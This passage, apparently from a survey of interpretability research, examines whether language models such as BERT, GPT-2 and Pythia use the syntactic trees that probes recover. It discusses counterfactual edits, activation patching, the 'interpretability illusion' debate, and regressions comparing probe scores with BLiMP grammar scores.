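Researchers can also edit one part of a parse instead of the whole tree. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) used sentences like "The skater the officers love ___ happy". The missing verb is outside the relative clause "the officers love", so it agrees with "skater". If BERT's vectors were edited to place the verb inside the clause, the verb BERT predicts should agree with "officers" instead.

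They began with the iterative projection method used for erasure. It gave them eight perpendicular directions that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside. Erasure would remove the part of the vector along these directions. They kept it and set its sign:

$$h^{+}=h_{\text{rest}}+\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{8}|w_i\cdot h|\,w_i \qquad h^{-}=h_{\text{rest}}-\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{8}|w_i\cdot h|\,w_i$$

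Here the $w_i$ are the directions, each of length 1, and $h_{\text{rest}}$ is the part of the vector perpendicular to all of them. All eight classifiers place $h^{+}$ inside a relative clause and $h^{-}$ outside one. The factor $\alpha$, set to 4, exaggerates the difference. Every verb in the classifiers' training sentences was in the past tense, so that the directions wouldn't also encode whether a verb was singular or plural.

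In the smaller BERT, writing "inside" into the vector at the missing verb raised the probability of the wrong verb by up to 14 percentage points, with the largest effect in layer 7. Writing "outside" lowered that probability by at most 2 points, but it was only 8% to begin with. In sentences where BERT had preferred the wrong verb, writing "outside" lowered it by up to 16 points.

The edits had no significant effect where English grammar predicts none, such as when both nouns have the same number or the sentence has no relative clause. Edits along random directions sometimes produced very small changes, but these didn't follow the predicted pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also had an effect on other types, though a weaker one, so BERT seems to represent these clauses partly as a single category.

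This result partly explains how BERT picks out the subject, a question left open by Lasri and colleagues' erasure of grammatical number. BERT apparently uses the boundary of the relative clause as one cue. However, a network could store whether a word is inside or outside the clause without storing a complete tree.

Classifiers could tell inside from outside in every layer, but the edits had the expected effect only in the middle layers (5 to 8). Ravfogel and colleagues treat this as another case of information that can be decoded but isn't used. They also warn that a missing effect is weaker evidence than a positive one, because they made linear edits to a model whose later layers are nonlinear.

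### Unfinished parses in GPT-2

GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so later words can't change an earlier word's vector. This matters in a sentence that starts "Even though the band left the party". Up to this point, "the party" looks like the object of "left". If the next words are "went on", "the party" is the subject of "went on", and "left" has no object.

Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, found that a structural probe can still follow the change. Before the model reads "went", the probe links "party" to "left". The vector for "went" is then closer to "party" than "left" is, so the minimum spanning tree drops the old edge even though neither earlier vector has changed. On ordinary text, the probe's distance correlation for the largest GPT-2 was 0.85, the same as for the smaller BERT.

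A minimum spanning tree always links all the words, so it can't represent an unfinished parse. Eisape and colleagues therefore used the state of a parser that keeps a stack of partial trees. At each step, this parser either links the top two trees, in one of two directions, or moves on to the next word. They trained three probes to predict these steps from GPT-2's vectors. One used distances and depths like those of the structural probe, one applied a small neural network to the top two items on the stack, and one used all the preceding words without a stack.

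They then edited GPT-2's vectors towards one of the two unfinished parses before it predicted the next words. Only edits made with the neural network that reads the stack changed the predictions as expected. For that purpose they had trained the probe with 40% dropout, following Tucker and colleagues. The largest effect was in the second layer of the small GPT-2, where an edit towards the reading in which the party went on made continuations like "went on" about eight times as likely on average. (The paper equates this with 3 nats, but a factor of eight is 3 bits, and 3 nats would be a factor of 20.)

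Eisape and colleagues call the effects small in absolute terms, which is compatible with a factor of eight if the continuations were very unlikely to begin with. The results for their control continuations, some of which fitted both readings and some neither, are a greater concern. The edits affected these controls in ways that were harder to interpret, so they may have changed more than the parse.

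The probe based on distances and depths, which is the one most like Hewitt and Manning's, failed this test even though the structural probe recovers parses well from GPT-2's vectors. So the experiment supports the idea that GPT-2 uses some encoding of the unfinished parse, but not the idea that it uses distances between vectors.

### Learning a direction from the output

Activation patching changes a network's vectors without needing a probe. The sentence "I know who the man liked" can end there, but "I know that the man liked" needs an object such as "him". Linguists call "who" a filler and the missing object after "liked" a gap. To find where a network stores information about the filler, a researcher can run it on both sentences, copy the vector for "man" from the first into the second, and see whether a full stop becomes more likely after "liked".

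The copied vector carries everything the network has recorded at that word, not just the filler. Distributed alignment search (DAS) narrows this down by learning a single direction $a$, of length 1, and copying only the part of the vector along it:

$$b'=b+\big((s-b)\cdot a\big)\,a$$

$b$ is the vector from the sentence being patched, and $s$ is the vector from the source sentence. The network stays frozen while training adjusts $a$ so that the patched network gives the output that fits the source sentence. Because the method searches for a direction that changes the output, success on sentences like those in training is weaker evidence than it seems. The more important test is whether the direction also works on sentences of a different kind.

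In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) ran this test on seven constructions that contain a gap, including questions, relative clauses and clefts such as "It was the boy that the man liked". They learned a direction from six constructions and tested it on the seventh, using Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters.

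For sentences with one clause, the directions changed the output significantly more in the seventh construction than in either of two controls, at every position from the filler to the verb. One control was subject-verb agreement. The other was a choice between verbs that need an object and verbs that don't, where the possible next words are again a full stop and "him". The second control matters more because a direction that only meant "end the sentence" would have worked there too.

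The transfer was weaker when one filler was a person and the other a thing, even within the same construction, although the usual accounts of these constructions don't treat the two differently. Directions learned from sentences with one clause also worked poorly at some positions in sentences with two, such as "I know who the boy said the man liked". They had an effect up to the first noun, before any word signals a second clause. The effect dropped sharply at "said" and recovered by "liked".

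Directions from common constructions tended to transfer to others, and rare constructions tended to benefit from them. One exception was topicalization ("Actually, the boy, the man liked"). Boguraev and colleagues found that it benefited surprisingly little for such a rare construction, and suggest that it has too little in common with the frequent ones. *Filling in the Mechanisms*, a 2026 follow-up on how language models learn these constructions, however, lists topicalization among those that benefit.

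The shared direction could encode little more than "an earlier word still needs a place". The network uses this abstract grammatical information, but representing it doesn't require a tree. A tree would also specify which verb the filler belongs to, and the weak transfer to sentences with two clauses gives little support for the claim that the direction does this.

### One direction, several languages

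Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues applied the same method across languages in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (August 2026). They learned a direction from sentences in one language and patched along it in another. The study covered four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters, 15 languages in all, and three constructions: subject-verb agreement, agreement between a name and a later pronoun, and gaps. Not every language had all three. Chinese, for example, doesn't mark grammatical number the way English does.

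All three transferred between languages significantly better than to the controls. In one control, the researchers kept the sentences but replaced the correct continuations with unrelated words, such as "dog" and "run" in place of "is" and "are". Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammar. It also occurred between languages written in different scripts, so shared pieces of words can't explain all of the transfer. Tests with new continuations for agreement and gaps made it less likely that the directions just linked translations of particular words.

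This is good evidence that the models reuse grammatical features across languages. Its value as evidence about hierarchy depends on the construction. In "James lied because he", the model only needs to match the pronoun to the one name in the sentence. In "The men near the cabinet are", the patch replaces the subject's number but doesn't test how the model identifies "men" as the subject.

### Changing one verb in 13 models

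*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, a May 2026 study of clause structure, measured how a patch affects the trees that a probe recovers. The probe had placed the pronoun and the last verb further apart in "What did she expect him to eat?" than in "What did she think he ate?", but the extra "to" or the meaning of the main verb might explain the difference.

To rule out the main verb's meaning as the cause of the difference, the researchers compared the first question with "What did she expect he ate?", which keeps the verb "expect". The difference remained in most layers of all 13 models. But still only the first question had "to" between the pronoun and the verb after it.

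They therefore kept the words fixed and patched only the main verb's vector, running "What did she expect him to eat?" with the vector for "think" in place of the one for "expect". Their theory of clause structure predicts that this will move "what" and "him" apart and bring "him" and "eat" together, and that the reverse patch will do the opposite. All four predictions held in 8 of the 13 models. If each prediction were a coin toss, all four would hold in about one model in 16. Swapping verbs that take the same kind of clause had no consistent effect.

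The word "to" can't have caused these changes, because it was present both before and after the patch. This makes a general effect of clause structure more plausible, but there are substantial exceptions. For example, one patch in Qwen3-4B moved the pronoun and the verb apart when the theory predicted the opposite, and the researchers have no principled explanation for why particular models depart from the pattern.

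The experiment shows that information about the main verb changes the vectors of later words in a structured way. It measures probe distances rather than the model's outputs, so it doesn't test whether those changes affect what the model predicts. The paper leaves that question open.

### Edits that leave the normal range

An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason. Gradient descent can produce vectors unlike any that the network computes from real text, and the network's response to them may be poor evidence of how it normally behaves. A related technique makes image classifiers fail by changing pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Tucker and colleagues argued in 2021 that their edits were different because both trees were valid readings of the sentence, but an edit toward a valid tree may still produce a vector unlike those from real text.

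The experiments show signs of this problem. When Tucker and colleagues injected correct trees in 2022, the probes with the most dropout became less helpful once they had pushed the error very low. The researchers suspected that the vectors had left the normal range. Ravfogel and colleagues quadrupled the size of the part of the vector that encodes relative clauses, although they report similar trends with other values. Even activation patching, which copies vectors from real sentences, can create unusual combinations. For example, replacing the vector for "expect" with the one for "think" gives the model roughly "What did she think him to eat?", which isn't grammatical English.

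### Waking a dormant pathway

Patching along a single direction carries a more specific risk, which *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrated with a network of three units. The network copies its input into units 1 and 3 and always leaves unit 2 at zero. Its output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3, so it returns the input through unit 3. Suppose we patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1.

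| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along unit 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along the diagonal of units 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both patches change the output to 5, but the network never uses the diagonal direction in the last row. Unit 1 varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, while unit 2 could affect the output but never varies. A patch along the diagonal moves half of the difference in unit 1 into unit 2, which activates a pathway that is dormant in every normal run.

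Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2. The model had to finish a sentence that first names Mary and John and then says that John gave a bottle of milk to someone, so the right answer is "Mary". Earlier work had traced how GPT-2 does this and found no significant contribution from the feed-forward part of layer 8, a small network that processes each word's vector separately. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction inside this part and another in the word vector that leaves layer 8. Patching along either direction should make GPT-2 answer "John". In the table, a reduction of 100% means that, on average, GPT-2 no longer prefers "Mary".

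| Patched | Reduction in preference for "Mary" (%) | Answers switched (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward part | −8 | 0.0 |
| Learned direction inside it | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Same direction, without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Learned direction in the word vector | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Same direction, without the part that can't affect the output | 127.5 | 63.1 |

Replacing the whole feed-forward part has no useful effect, but replacing one direction within it removes almost half the preference. Most of that effect disappears when we remove the component of the direction that doesn't affect the rest of the network, just as the diagonal patch depends on unit 1. The direction in the word vector keeps most of its effect under the same test.

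Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard the effect as a normal fact about how networks arrange information. They argue that the test would even reject unit 3, the correct answer in the three-unit network. Removing the part of unit 3's direction that can't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that a patch along this remainder changes the output only from 1 to 1.8.

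Their figure seems to result from leaving the remainder shorter than length 1. At length 1, which the patching formula requires, the output is 5 and unit 3 passes. But the diagonal passes too, because the three-unit network has only one output and so the remainder points the same way whatever direction we start from. The test therefore can't separate good directions from bad ones in this example, which supports Wu and colleagues' objection for a different reason. This problem doesn't arise in GPT-2, where the feed-forward part has 768 outputs.

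They also object that a patch which switches 4.2% of answers doesn't count as a finding. Patches in their own work routinely switch far more, such as about 85% on a reasoning task. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to one answer, so a single component that removes nearly half the preference is important even if it rarely switches the answer alone. This argument seems right for judging the strength of an effect, but someone who looked at the share of switched answers would probably not have been misled by this direction.

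This problem is less likely to affect the work on gaps and on multilingual grammar. Both studies patched the vectors that leave a whole layer, where Makelov and colleagues consider the illusion less likely. There is also no obvious reason why a dormant pathway that happened to work for one construction would work for six others, or in another language.

### How much freedom an intervention should have

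Sutter and colleagues' proof about causal abstraction implies that passing an intervention test means nothing if the test allows arbitrarily complex maps. A single direction is far simpler than such a map, but the three-layer probes that worked best for Tucker and colleagues are somewhat closer to one. They may have outperformed linear probes because BERT encodes trees in a non-linear form, or because a flexible probe can find more ways to disturb the output.

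What a method is trained on also matters. Tucker and colleagues trained their probes on trees from the Penn Treebank, without using BERT's predictions, so training could not search for changes that turn "was" into "were". DAS is trained on exactly such changes, so its results depend much more on tests with new constructions, new languages and controls that share the same possible answers.

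## Do models whose trees are easier to decode have better grammar?

Editing a parse and watching the output tests one network at a time, on sentences that researchers write for the purpose. Comparing many networks takes less work. If language models use the trees that probes recover, models with more accurate trees might be better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) compared 32 models in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* and found almost no relationship between how easily a model's trees can be decoded and how good its grammar is. They conclude that probing fails to reveal a model's knowledge of syntax, and that the question of whether the model uses the trees therefore doesn't arise. Their result is a good reason not to rank models by their probe scores, but it is much weaker evidence about whether any of the models uses a tree.

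### Testing grammar with minimal pairs

The grammar scores come from BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one respect, only one of which is grammatical, such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) built the benchmark's 67 sets of 1,000 pairs by writing templates and filling them from a vocabulary of over 3,000 entries. When 20 people judged each pair in a sample, the majority judgment matched the label 96.4% of the time, and individual judgments matched it 88.6% of the time. GPT-2 scored 81.5%, and a model that uses only runs of five words scored 61.2%.

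A model hardly needs a tree to do well on some of the sets. To prefer "Rachelle had bought that chair" to "that chairs", it only has to compare two neighbouring words, and the five-word model got 70% of such pairs right. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) also criticizes the templates for often producing implausible sentences with little variety in structure. Warstadt and colleagues had already argued that both sentences in a pair are equally implausible, so the difference in probability still comes from the grammar. That seems right, but it doesn't address the lack of variety.

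### Three probes and a control

Agarwal and colleagues tested 21 models that read from left to right, 7 that read in both directions, and 4 that combine the two designs. The largest had 8 billion parameters. They trained three syntactic probes on each:

- a structural probe with 256 dimensions
- an orthogonal probe, which rotates the word vectors and then stretches or shrinks each dimension
- a head-word probe, which learns to pick each word's head, so its score counts directed edges

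The researchers trained the probes on automatic Universal Dependencies parses of the Penn Treebank. Before training, they subtracted each word's context-free vector from its vector at every layer to reduce the influence of word meaning. For each model, they chose the layer where the probe scored best on the treebank, then applied that probe to the grammatical sentence in every BLiMP pair.

This gave two numbers per model, the average probe score $x$ and the share of pairs passed $y$, and a regression fitted the line

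$$y=\beta_0+\beta_1x+\varepsilon$$

A model with generally better vectors might do well on both tree decoding and grammar without any connection between the two. The researchers therefore trained a control probe to predict how similar two words are, measured by the distance between their fixed GloVe vectors. The probe used only pairs of words with the same part of speech, so it couldn't gain from distinguishing nouns from verbs. They trained it on the layers chosen for the structural probe and, separately, on those chosen for the head-word probe.

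| Probe | Slope | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Word similarity, structural probe's layers | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |
| Word similarity, head-word probe's layers | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.117 |

The slope of 0.133 means that a model with a UUAS 10 points higher has a BLiMP score about 1.3 points higher. If there were no relationship, a slope at least this steep would turn up 11.7% of the time. Adjusted R² is the share of the variation in BLiMP scores that the line explains, with a small correction that can make it negative. The only probe that significantly predicts overall BLiMP scores was trained on word similarity, and it explains only about 12% of the variation.

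### One phenomenon out of 13

Agarwal and colleagues also ran the regressions separately for 13 grammatical phenomena (Warstadt and colleagues count 12) and corrected the p-values for the number of tests. For the structural probe, seven slopes were positive and six negative. Subject-verb agreement and gaps, where a tree ought to help most, had slightly negative slopes.

The one exception was anaphor agreement, as in "Many girls insulted themselves" versus "Many girls insulted herself". The structural probe's slope was 0.165, with a p-value of 0.019 and an adjusted R² of 0.268. The orthogonal probe did slightly better, but this is little extra evidence because the two probes' scores are highly correlated across models. The head-word probe showed no relationship.

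The control probe casts doubt on this result indirectly. It doesn't predict anaphor agreement, and adding it to the regression leaves the structural probe's slope almost unchanged, so general vector quality, at least as this probe measures it, doesn't explain the exception. But the control probe predicts irregular verb forms ("Aaron broke the unicycle" versus "Aaron broken the unicycle"), with a p-value of 0.009 and an adjusted R² of 0.299. Agarwal and colleagues argue that if a probe with no syntax can predict one grammatical phenomenon this well, it means little that a syntactic probe also predicts one.

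One could doubt the comparison, because irregular forms depend on knowledge of individual words, and a probe for word similarity might have a real connection with that. The more serious problem with anaphor agreement is that nearly all the models score between 93% and 100% on it. The regression is therefore fitting differences of a few points, and the researchers themselves suggest that this may have produced the result.

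### Finding the edge and passing the pair

A tree score averages over many edges, most of them irrelevant to the pair. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the verb agrees with "prints". A predicted tree that attaches the verb to "vase" instead but gets every other edge right scores 83% (five of six edges). This is higher than the average UUAS of any of the 32 models.

Agarwal and colleagues therefore took four difficult sets, two on agreement and two on gaps, and looked only at the critical edge in each pair, such as the one between "prints" and "aggravate". They checked whether the structural probe found this edge and whether the model passed. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes matched for only 40% to 60% of pairs in most models.

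To interpret this figure, we need to know how often the outcomes would match by chance. If the probe finds the edge in a share $a$ of the sentences, the model passes a share $b$ of the pairs, and the two are unrelated, they match in

$$ab+(1-a)(1-b)$$

of cases. With $a=0.6$ and $b=0.7$, this is 54%. If the model instead passed every pair whose edge the probe found, the match would be 90%. So a match of around half is roughly what unrelated outcomes would give when both rates are in the middle range, as they mostly are in these three sets.

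For agreement, however, the timing is a problem. A left-to-right model predicts "aggravate" from the vector of "vase", the word before it, and computes a vector for "aggravate" only after reading it. The probe needs this later vector to find the edge between "prints" and "aggravate", so the model can't have used that edge to choose the verb. A fairer test would look for the subject in the vectors available before the verb, as the experiments on unfinished parses did.

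This objection doesn't apply to the gap sets. In "Marcus had remembered who some lady disliked", the model has to accept a full stop after "disliked", and by then it has vectors for both ends of the critical edge. The match was no better on these sets, which makes them the stronger evidence.

Last, the researchers tested whether UUAS was higher on sentences from pairs a model passed than on sentences from pairs it failed. They did this for each model and each of the 67 sets. Only eight sets had a significant difference in at least five models. The researchers describe the scores as largely overlapping in over 85% of the sets.

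A non-significant result is weak evidence here, because a model that passes 97% of a set leaves only 30 failures to compare. The sentences in a set also share a template, so their trees differ in few ways that matter. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that probes miss more of the long and deep edges, so some of the remaining variation in UUAS probably comes from the sentences rather than the model.

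### How much 32 models can rule out

The reported slope and p-value for the structural probe imply a correlation of about 0.28 between UUAS and BLiMP scores. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.57, so the data are compatible with both no relationship and a fairly strong one. With 32 models, a test like this would detect a true correlation of 0.3 only about 40% of the time. Even that estimate is optimistic because it treats the models as independent, when many are closely related, including four sizes each of GPT-2, Pythia and T5.

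The models are also too similar in quality, which makes any relationship harder to see. Their UUAS on BLiMP runs from about 65% to 80%, and their overall BLiMP scores from about 78% to 86%. Adding a few bad models would probably produce a relationship, but it would only show that models that have learned little English do badly on both tests. A model trained on shuffled words, for example, gives a UUAS below 10% and would presumably fail many of the BLiMP pairs too. It would be more useful to compare competent models that differ more than these do.

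Pooling different architectures in one regression could also hide a positive correlation between tree scores and grammar scores within each type of model. Models that read in both directions have an advantage on probes, and their BLiMP scores are calculated differently, from the probability of each word given all the others.

Finally, the probes decoded trees only from the grammatical sentence of each pair, while passing depends on how the model compares the two sentences. "The prints of every vase aggravates Nina" has the same tree as its grammatical partner. To reject it, a model must use the tree, or some other way, to find the subject, and must also detect that the subject is plural and the verb singular. Two models with equally good trees could differ in how well they detect number.

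### No correlation between models, but a role within each

Suppose all 32 models used a tree to choose verb forms, and every tree was accurate enough for the job. If some models stored the tree as squared distances and others stored it in a form that suits the structural probe less well, probe scores would vary between models without reflecting any difference in grammar. Erasing the tree would still ruin every model's choice of verb forms.

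In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) found something close to this in BERT, though for attention rather than distances between vectors. They measured how well they could read a dependency tree off the attention heads by linking words that attend strongly to each other. This score did not correlate with capabilities across models trained from different random starting points.

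They then changed the training. An extra term in the training objective penalized attention between words that share an edge in the tree:

$$L=L_{\text{prediction}}+\lambda\sum_{(i,j)\in\text{tree}}\gamma(i,j)$$

Here $\gamma(i,j)$ is the largest attention weight between the two words, and a positive $\lambda$ discourages attention between them. In normal training, tree-like attention appeared abruptly and BLiMP scores rose soon after. When the penalty was applied throughout training, neither happened. Chen and colleagues conclude that BERT needs tree-like attention to develop its grammatical abilities.

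The penalty doesn't isolate syntax, because words that share an edge are often informative about each other's meaning too, and the penalized models also became worse at predicting words in general. The experiment also tests what BERT needs in order to learn, which may differ from what the finished network uses. But it does show that a feature can matter to every model in a group without predicting which of them is best. More of the feature didn't help either, since rewarding tree-like attention throughout training led to a worse model in the end.

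A strong correlation in Agarwal and colleagues' data would have left open whether models use the trees, just as the weak one does. Larger models trained on more text might have both clearer trees and better grammar without using the trees to produce the grammar. Neither result can replace experiments that change the vectors, some of which did alter the output in the way expected from the new parse.

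### When the output is a poor measure of grammar

So far, BLiMP scores have been the measure of a model's grammatical knowledge. But these scores are based on sentence probabilities, which also depend on how common the words are and how plausible the meaning is. Two studies from 2026 instead trained probes to recognize grammatical sentences directly, without decoding a tree.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, built a simple probe by averaging the vectors of grammatical sentences and those of ungrammatical ones, then taking the direction from one average to the other. They took these sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, and tested the probe on sentence pairs from BLiMP. In 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters, they compared how often the probe and the model's own probabilities favoured the grammatical sentence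 of a pair. The probe's accuracy ranged from 13.4 points below that of the probabilities to 6.9 points above it, and the probe did better in larger models.

In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on 50,000 ordinary sentences and copies damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. The probe did better than sentence probability on BLiMP, and its scores correlated only weakly with probability. But probability did better on Dutch minimal pairs in all four models tested.

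Li and Kim infer that grammatical information in a model's vectors doesn't necessarily reach its output probabilities, which would weaken any correlation between probe scores and BLiMP scores. Their result isn't quite evidence that the model leaves this information unused, though, because its output probabilities depend on everything that makes a sentence likely, while the probe was trained with labels to pick out grammar alone. Li and Kim also note that nobody has yet connected the direction they found to the model's representation of sentence structure.

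### Promising and telling

A better test of whether a model encodes information without using it would compare a probe's results with the same model's answers on the same sentences. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) did this for a construction in which the nearest noun is sometimes the wrong answer. Mary is the one to leave in "John told Mary to leave", which linguists call object control, but John is the one to leave in "John promised Mary to leave", which they call subject control.

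They wrote 48 sentences in English, Chinese and German, half of each type, and measured three things for each sentence:

1. **Behaviour:** whether the model gives the right name a higher probability, either as the answer to a question or in a choice between two paraphrases.
2. **Readout:** whether the right name scores higher when the model's own output matrix is applied to the vectors of an earlier layer.
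3. **Probe:** whether a linear classifier can tell from the vectors which name is right.

Averaged over all the sentences, the probe scored at least as high as the readout in all seven models, and the readout at least as high as behaviour. The next table shows results for two sizes of Qwen3, both trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Prompt | Type of control | Behaviour | Best probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
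| 0.6 billion parameters | Question | Object | 0.583 | 0.847 |
| | Question | Subject | 0.250 | 0.903 |
| | Paraphrase | Object | 0.708 | 0.847 |
| | Paraphrase | Subject | 0.500 | 0.903 |
| 14 billion parameters | Question | Object | 0.833 | 1.000 |
| | Question | Subject | 0.792 | 1.000 |
| | Paraphrase | Object | 0.958 | 1.000 |
| | Paraphrase | Subject | 0.583 | 1.000 |

The largest gap is in the small model, which answers 6 of the 24 subject-control questions correctly, while a probe gets about 90% right. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the answer but relies on the nearest noun when it responds. They report that the subject-control gap persists at 14 billion parameters.

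### Does the probe find the answer or the verb?

The ordering of the three measures partly reflects how they are scored. The readout score is the best over all layers, and the probe score is the best over all layers and five combinations of word vectors, while the behaviour score is an average of two prompts. The 14-billion-parameter model has 40 layers, so its probe score is the best of 200. If 200 independent classifiers guessed at random on 48 sentences, the best would get about 34 right, or 70%. Neighbouring layers are similar, so picking the best probe inflates the score by less than this, but three of the seven models have best probe scores between 60% and 67%, which is hardly evidence that they encode anything.

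A more damaging possibility is that the probe memorized verbs. All eight German subject-control sentences use "versprach" (promised), so a probe could learn that this verb goes with the subject. Lu and colleagues checked this by training the probe on sentences without a given verb, then testing it on sentences with that verb. In the small model, accuracy on subject control fell from 0.903 to 0.472, slightly below chance. The largest gap in the study therefore arose mostly because the probe had learned particular verbs. Lu and colleagues accept that their interpretation is clean only for the largest model.

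In that model, the probe passed the check easily, scoring 0.986 before and 0.972 after. Both scores stayed above 0.9 from layer 12 to layer 25, so a lucky choice of layer doesn't explain them. The check can't make up for having only 24 subject-control sentences, and it doesn't rule out another shortcut. In this dataset, the right name depends entirely on the type of verb, so a probe that could tell promising from commanding in three languages would get every answer right without any information about who does what in the sentence. "John was told by Mary to leave" would test for this shortcut, because "told" is a commanding verb but the right answer is the first name.

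The large model's behaviour is also less clear than it looks in the table. Its biggest gap is on paraphrases, where it chooses between two listed options. When Lu and colleagues balanced the order of the options, the model got 94% or 96% of the subject-control sentences right, depending on the format, and slightly fewer of the object-control ones. With the question prompt, it got 19 of 24 right for subject control and 20 of 24 for object control. So the large model does seem to use the information, at least when the prompt doesn't favour one option by its position.

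Many small models can't reliably answer questions, so a wrong answer may be weak evidence about their grammar. For this reason, Wang and colleagues avoided prompts that ask questions.

Lu and colleagues also pushed the vectors along the probe's direction, but this didn't correct any of the small model's 18 wrong answers to subject-control questions. Copying whole vectors from another sentence of the same type did help, most at layer 26, ten layers after the probe's best layer. They take this to mean that the model's output depends on a different form of the information from the one the probe reads. But they tried the push only on the small model, where the probe's direction doesn't carry over to new verbs, so there was little reason to expect it to change the answers. The 14-billion-parameter model, where the direction does carry over, would be a much better test.

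## What do probes show when the grammar is known in advance?

A probe on English sentences can succeed through a cue that nobody controlled for, such as the difference between verbs of promising and verbs of commanding. This is less likely with artificial languages, because the experimenter writes the rules. Every string then has a known structure, and we can work out which shortcuts would also give the right answers. If the task is a calculation, we can also write down several ways to do it and check which one fits the network's vectors.

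### Two ways to do a sum

In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) trained small recurrent networks on bracketed sums such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)). The networks read one symbol at a time and output the value at the end. Gated recurrent units (GRUs), which learn what to keep in memory and what to overwrite, performed best. Most of the GRUs also handled sums longer than any in training, though their errors grew slowly with length.

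At least two methods can compute the answer in a single pass. The recursive method works out each bracket separately and stores unfinished results until the inner bracket closes. The cumulative method keeps one running total and adds or subtracts each number as soon as it arrives. It stores the signs in front of the open brackets rather than unfinished results.

| Symbols read | Recursive: current bracket | Recursive: stored result | Cumulative: running total |
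|---|---|---|---|
| ( 5 | 5 | none | 5 |
| − ( ( 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| − 3 | −1 | 5 | 6 |
| ) + 7 | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| ) ) | −1 | none | −1 |

After the 3, the recursive method holds −1, the value of (2 − 3). The cumulative method holds 6, because the minus sign outside the brackets turns "− 3" into "+ 3". Both methods end at −1, so we can't tell from the answers alone which one a network uses.

Hupkes and colleagues therefore trained linear probes on the best GRU to predict each method's values after every symbol. On 5,000 sums of nine numbers, the predictions correlated with the actual values at 0.95 for the cumulative method and 0.52 for the recursive one. Some of the 0.52 probably arises because the two methods give the same values at the start and end of every sum. Another probe predicted whether the next number should be added or subtracted, with 93% accuracy on sums of this length.

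The fit was poor for sums that nest to the right, such as (5 − (2 − (3 − 7))), and the GRU also performed much worse on them. This is odd, because no number follows a closing bracket in these sums, so the cumulative method never needs its stored signs. Hupkes and colleagues do not explain the mismatch.

A third method, which ignores the brackets and applies the sign directly in front of each number, might explain this pattern. It gets every left-nested sum right, such as (((5 − 2) − 3) + 7), but often gets right-nested sums wrong. The GRU can't rely on this shortcut alone, because the GRU does well on mixed sums, but combining the shortcut with the cumulative method would produce the observed pattern. In the example, the shortcut's total after the 3 is 0, so a probe could test for this method too.

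### Parsing strings of hundreds of symbols

A context-free grammar is a set of rules for building strings from a single root symbol. Each rule replaces one symbol with a sequence of symbols. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, wrote grammars in which six rounds of replacement produce strings of up to 729 symbols. The hardest grammars use only three symbols in the final string, so short stretches of the string are very ambiguous. In one grammar, "3 3 1" can be a phrase of type 8, or a phrase of type 9 ("3 3") followed by the first symbol of the next phrase.

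The standard way to parse such strings is dynamic programming. The parser records which stretches of the string could form which phrases, then combines neighbouring phrases into larger ones.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained several versions of GPT-2 to predict the next symbol, without showing them any trees. They then trained a linear probe to predict the type of phrase that each symbol belongs to at each level of the tree. The probe could combine vectors from the whole string, with weights that depended only on position. The table gives the probe's accuracy on the hardest grammar. In the "relative attention" version, attention depends partly on the distance between symbols. The untrained network has the same design. In the "fixed attention" version, each head always averages over the same number of preceding symbols.

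| Level of the tree | Relative attention (%) | Fixed attention (%) | Untrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (smallest phrases) | 100 | 100 | 71.3 |
| 5 | 97.5 | 98.2 | 49.9 |
| 4 | 94.8 | 95.8 | 44.6 |
| 3 | 92.9 | 93.2 | 59.1 |
| 2 (largest phrases) | 93.5 | 93.5 | 68.6 |

Training adds 25 to 50 points, depending on the level. The untrained network does fairly well on the largest phrases, probably because a string has only two or three of them, so a symbol's position is a good clue. Another probe, which predicts whether a symbol ends a phrase, is much less informative at this level. Few symbols end a large phrase, so the probe scored 99.8% on the trained network and 99.4% on the untrained one.

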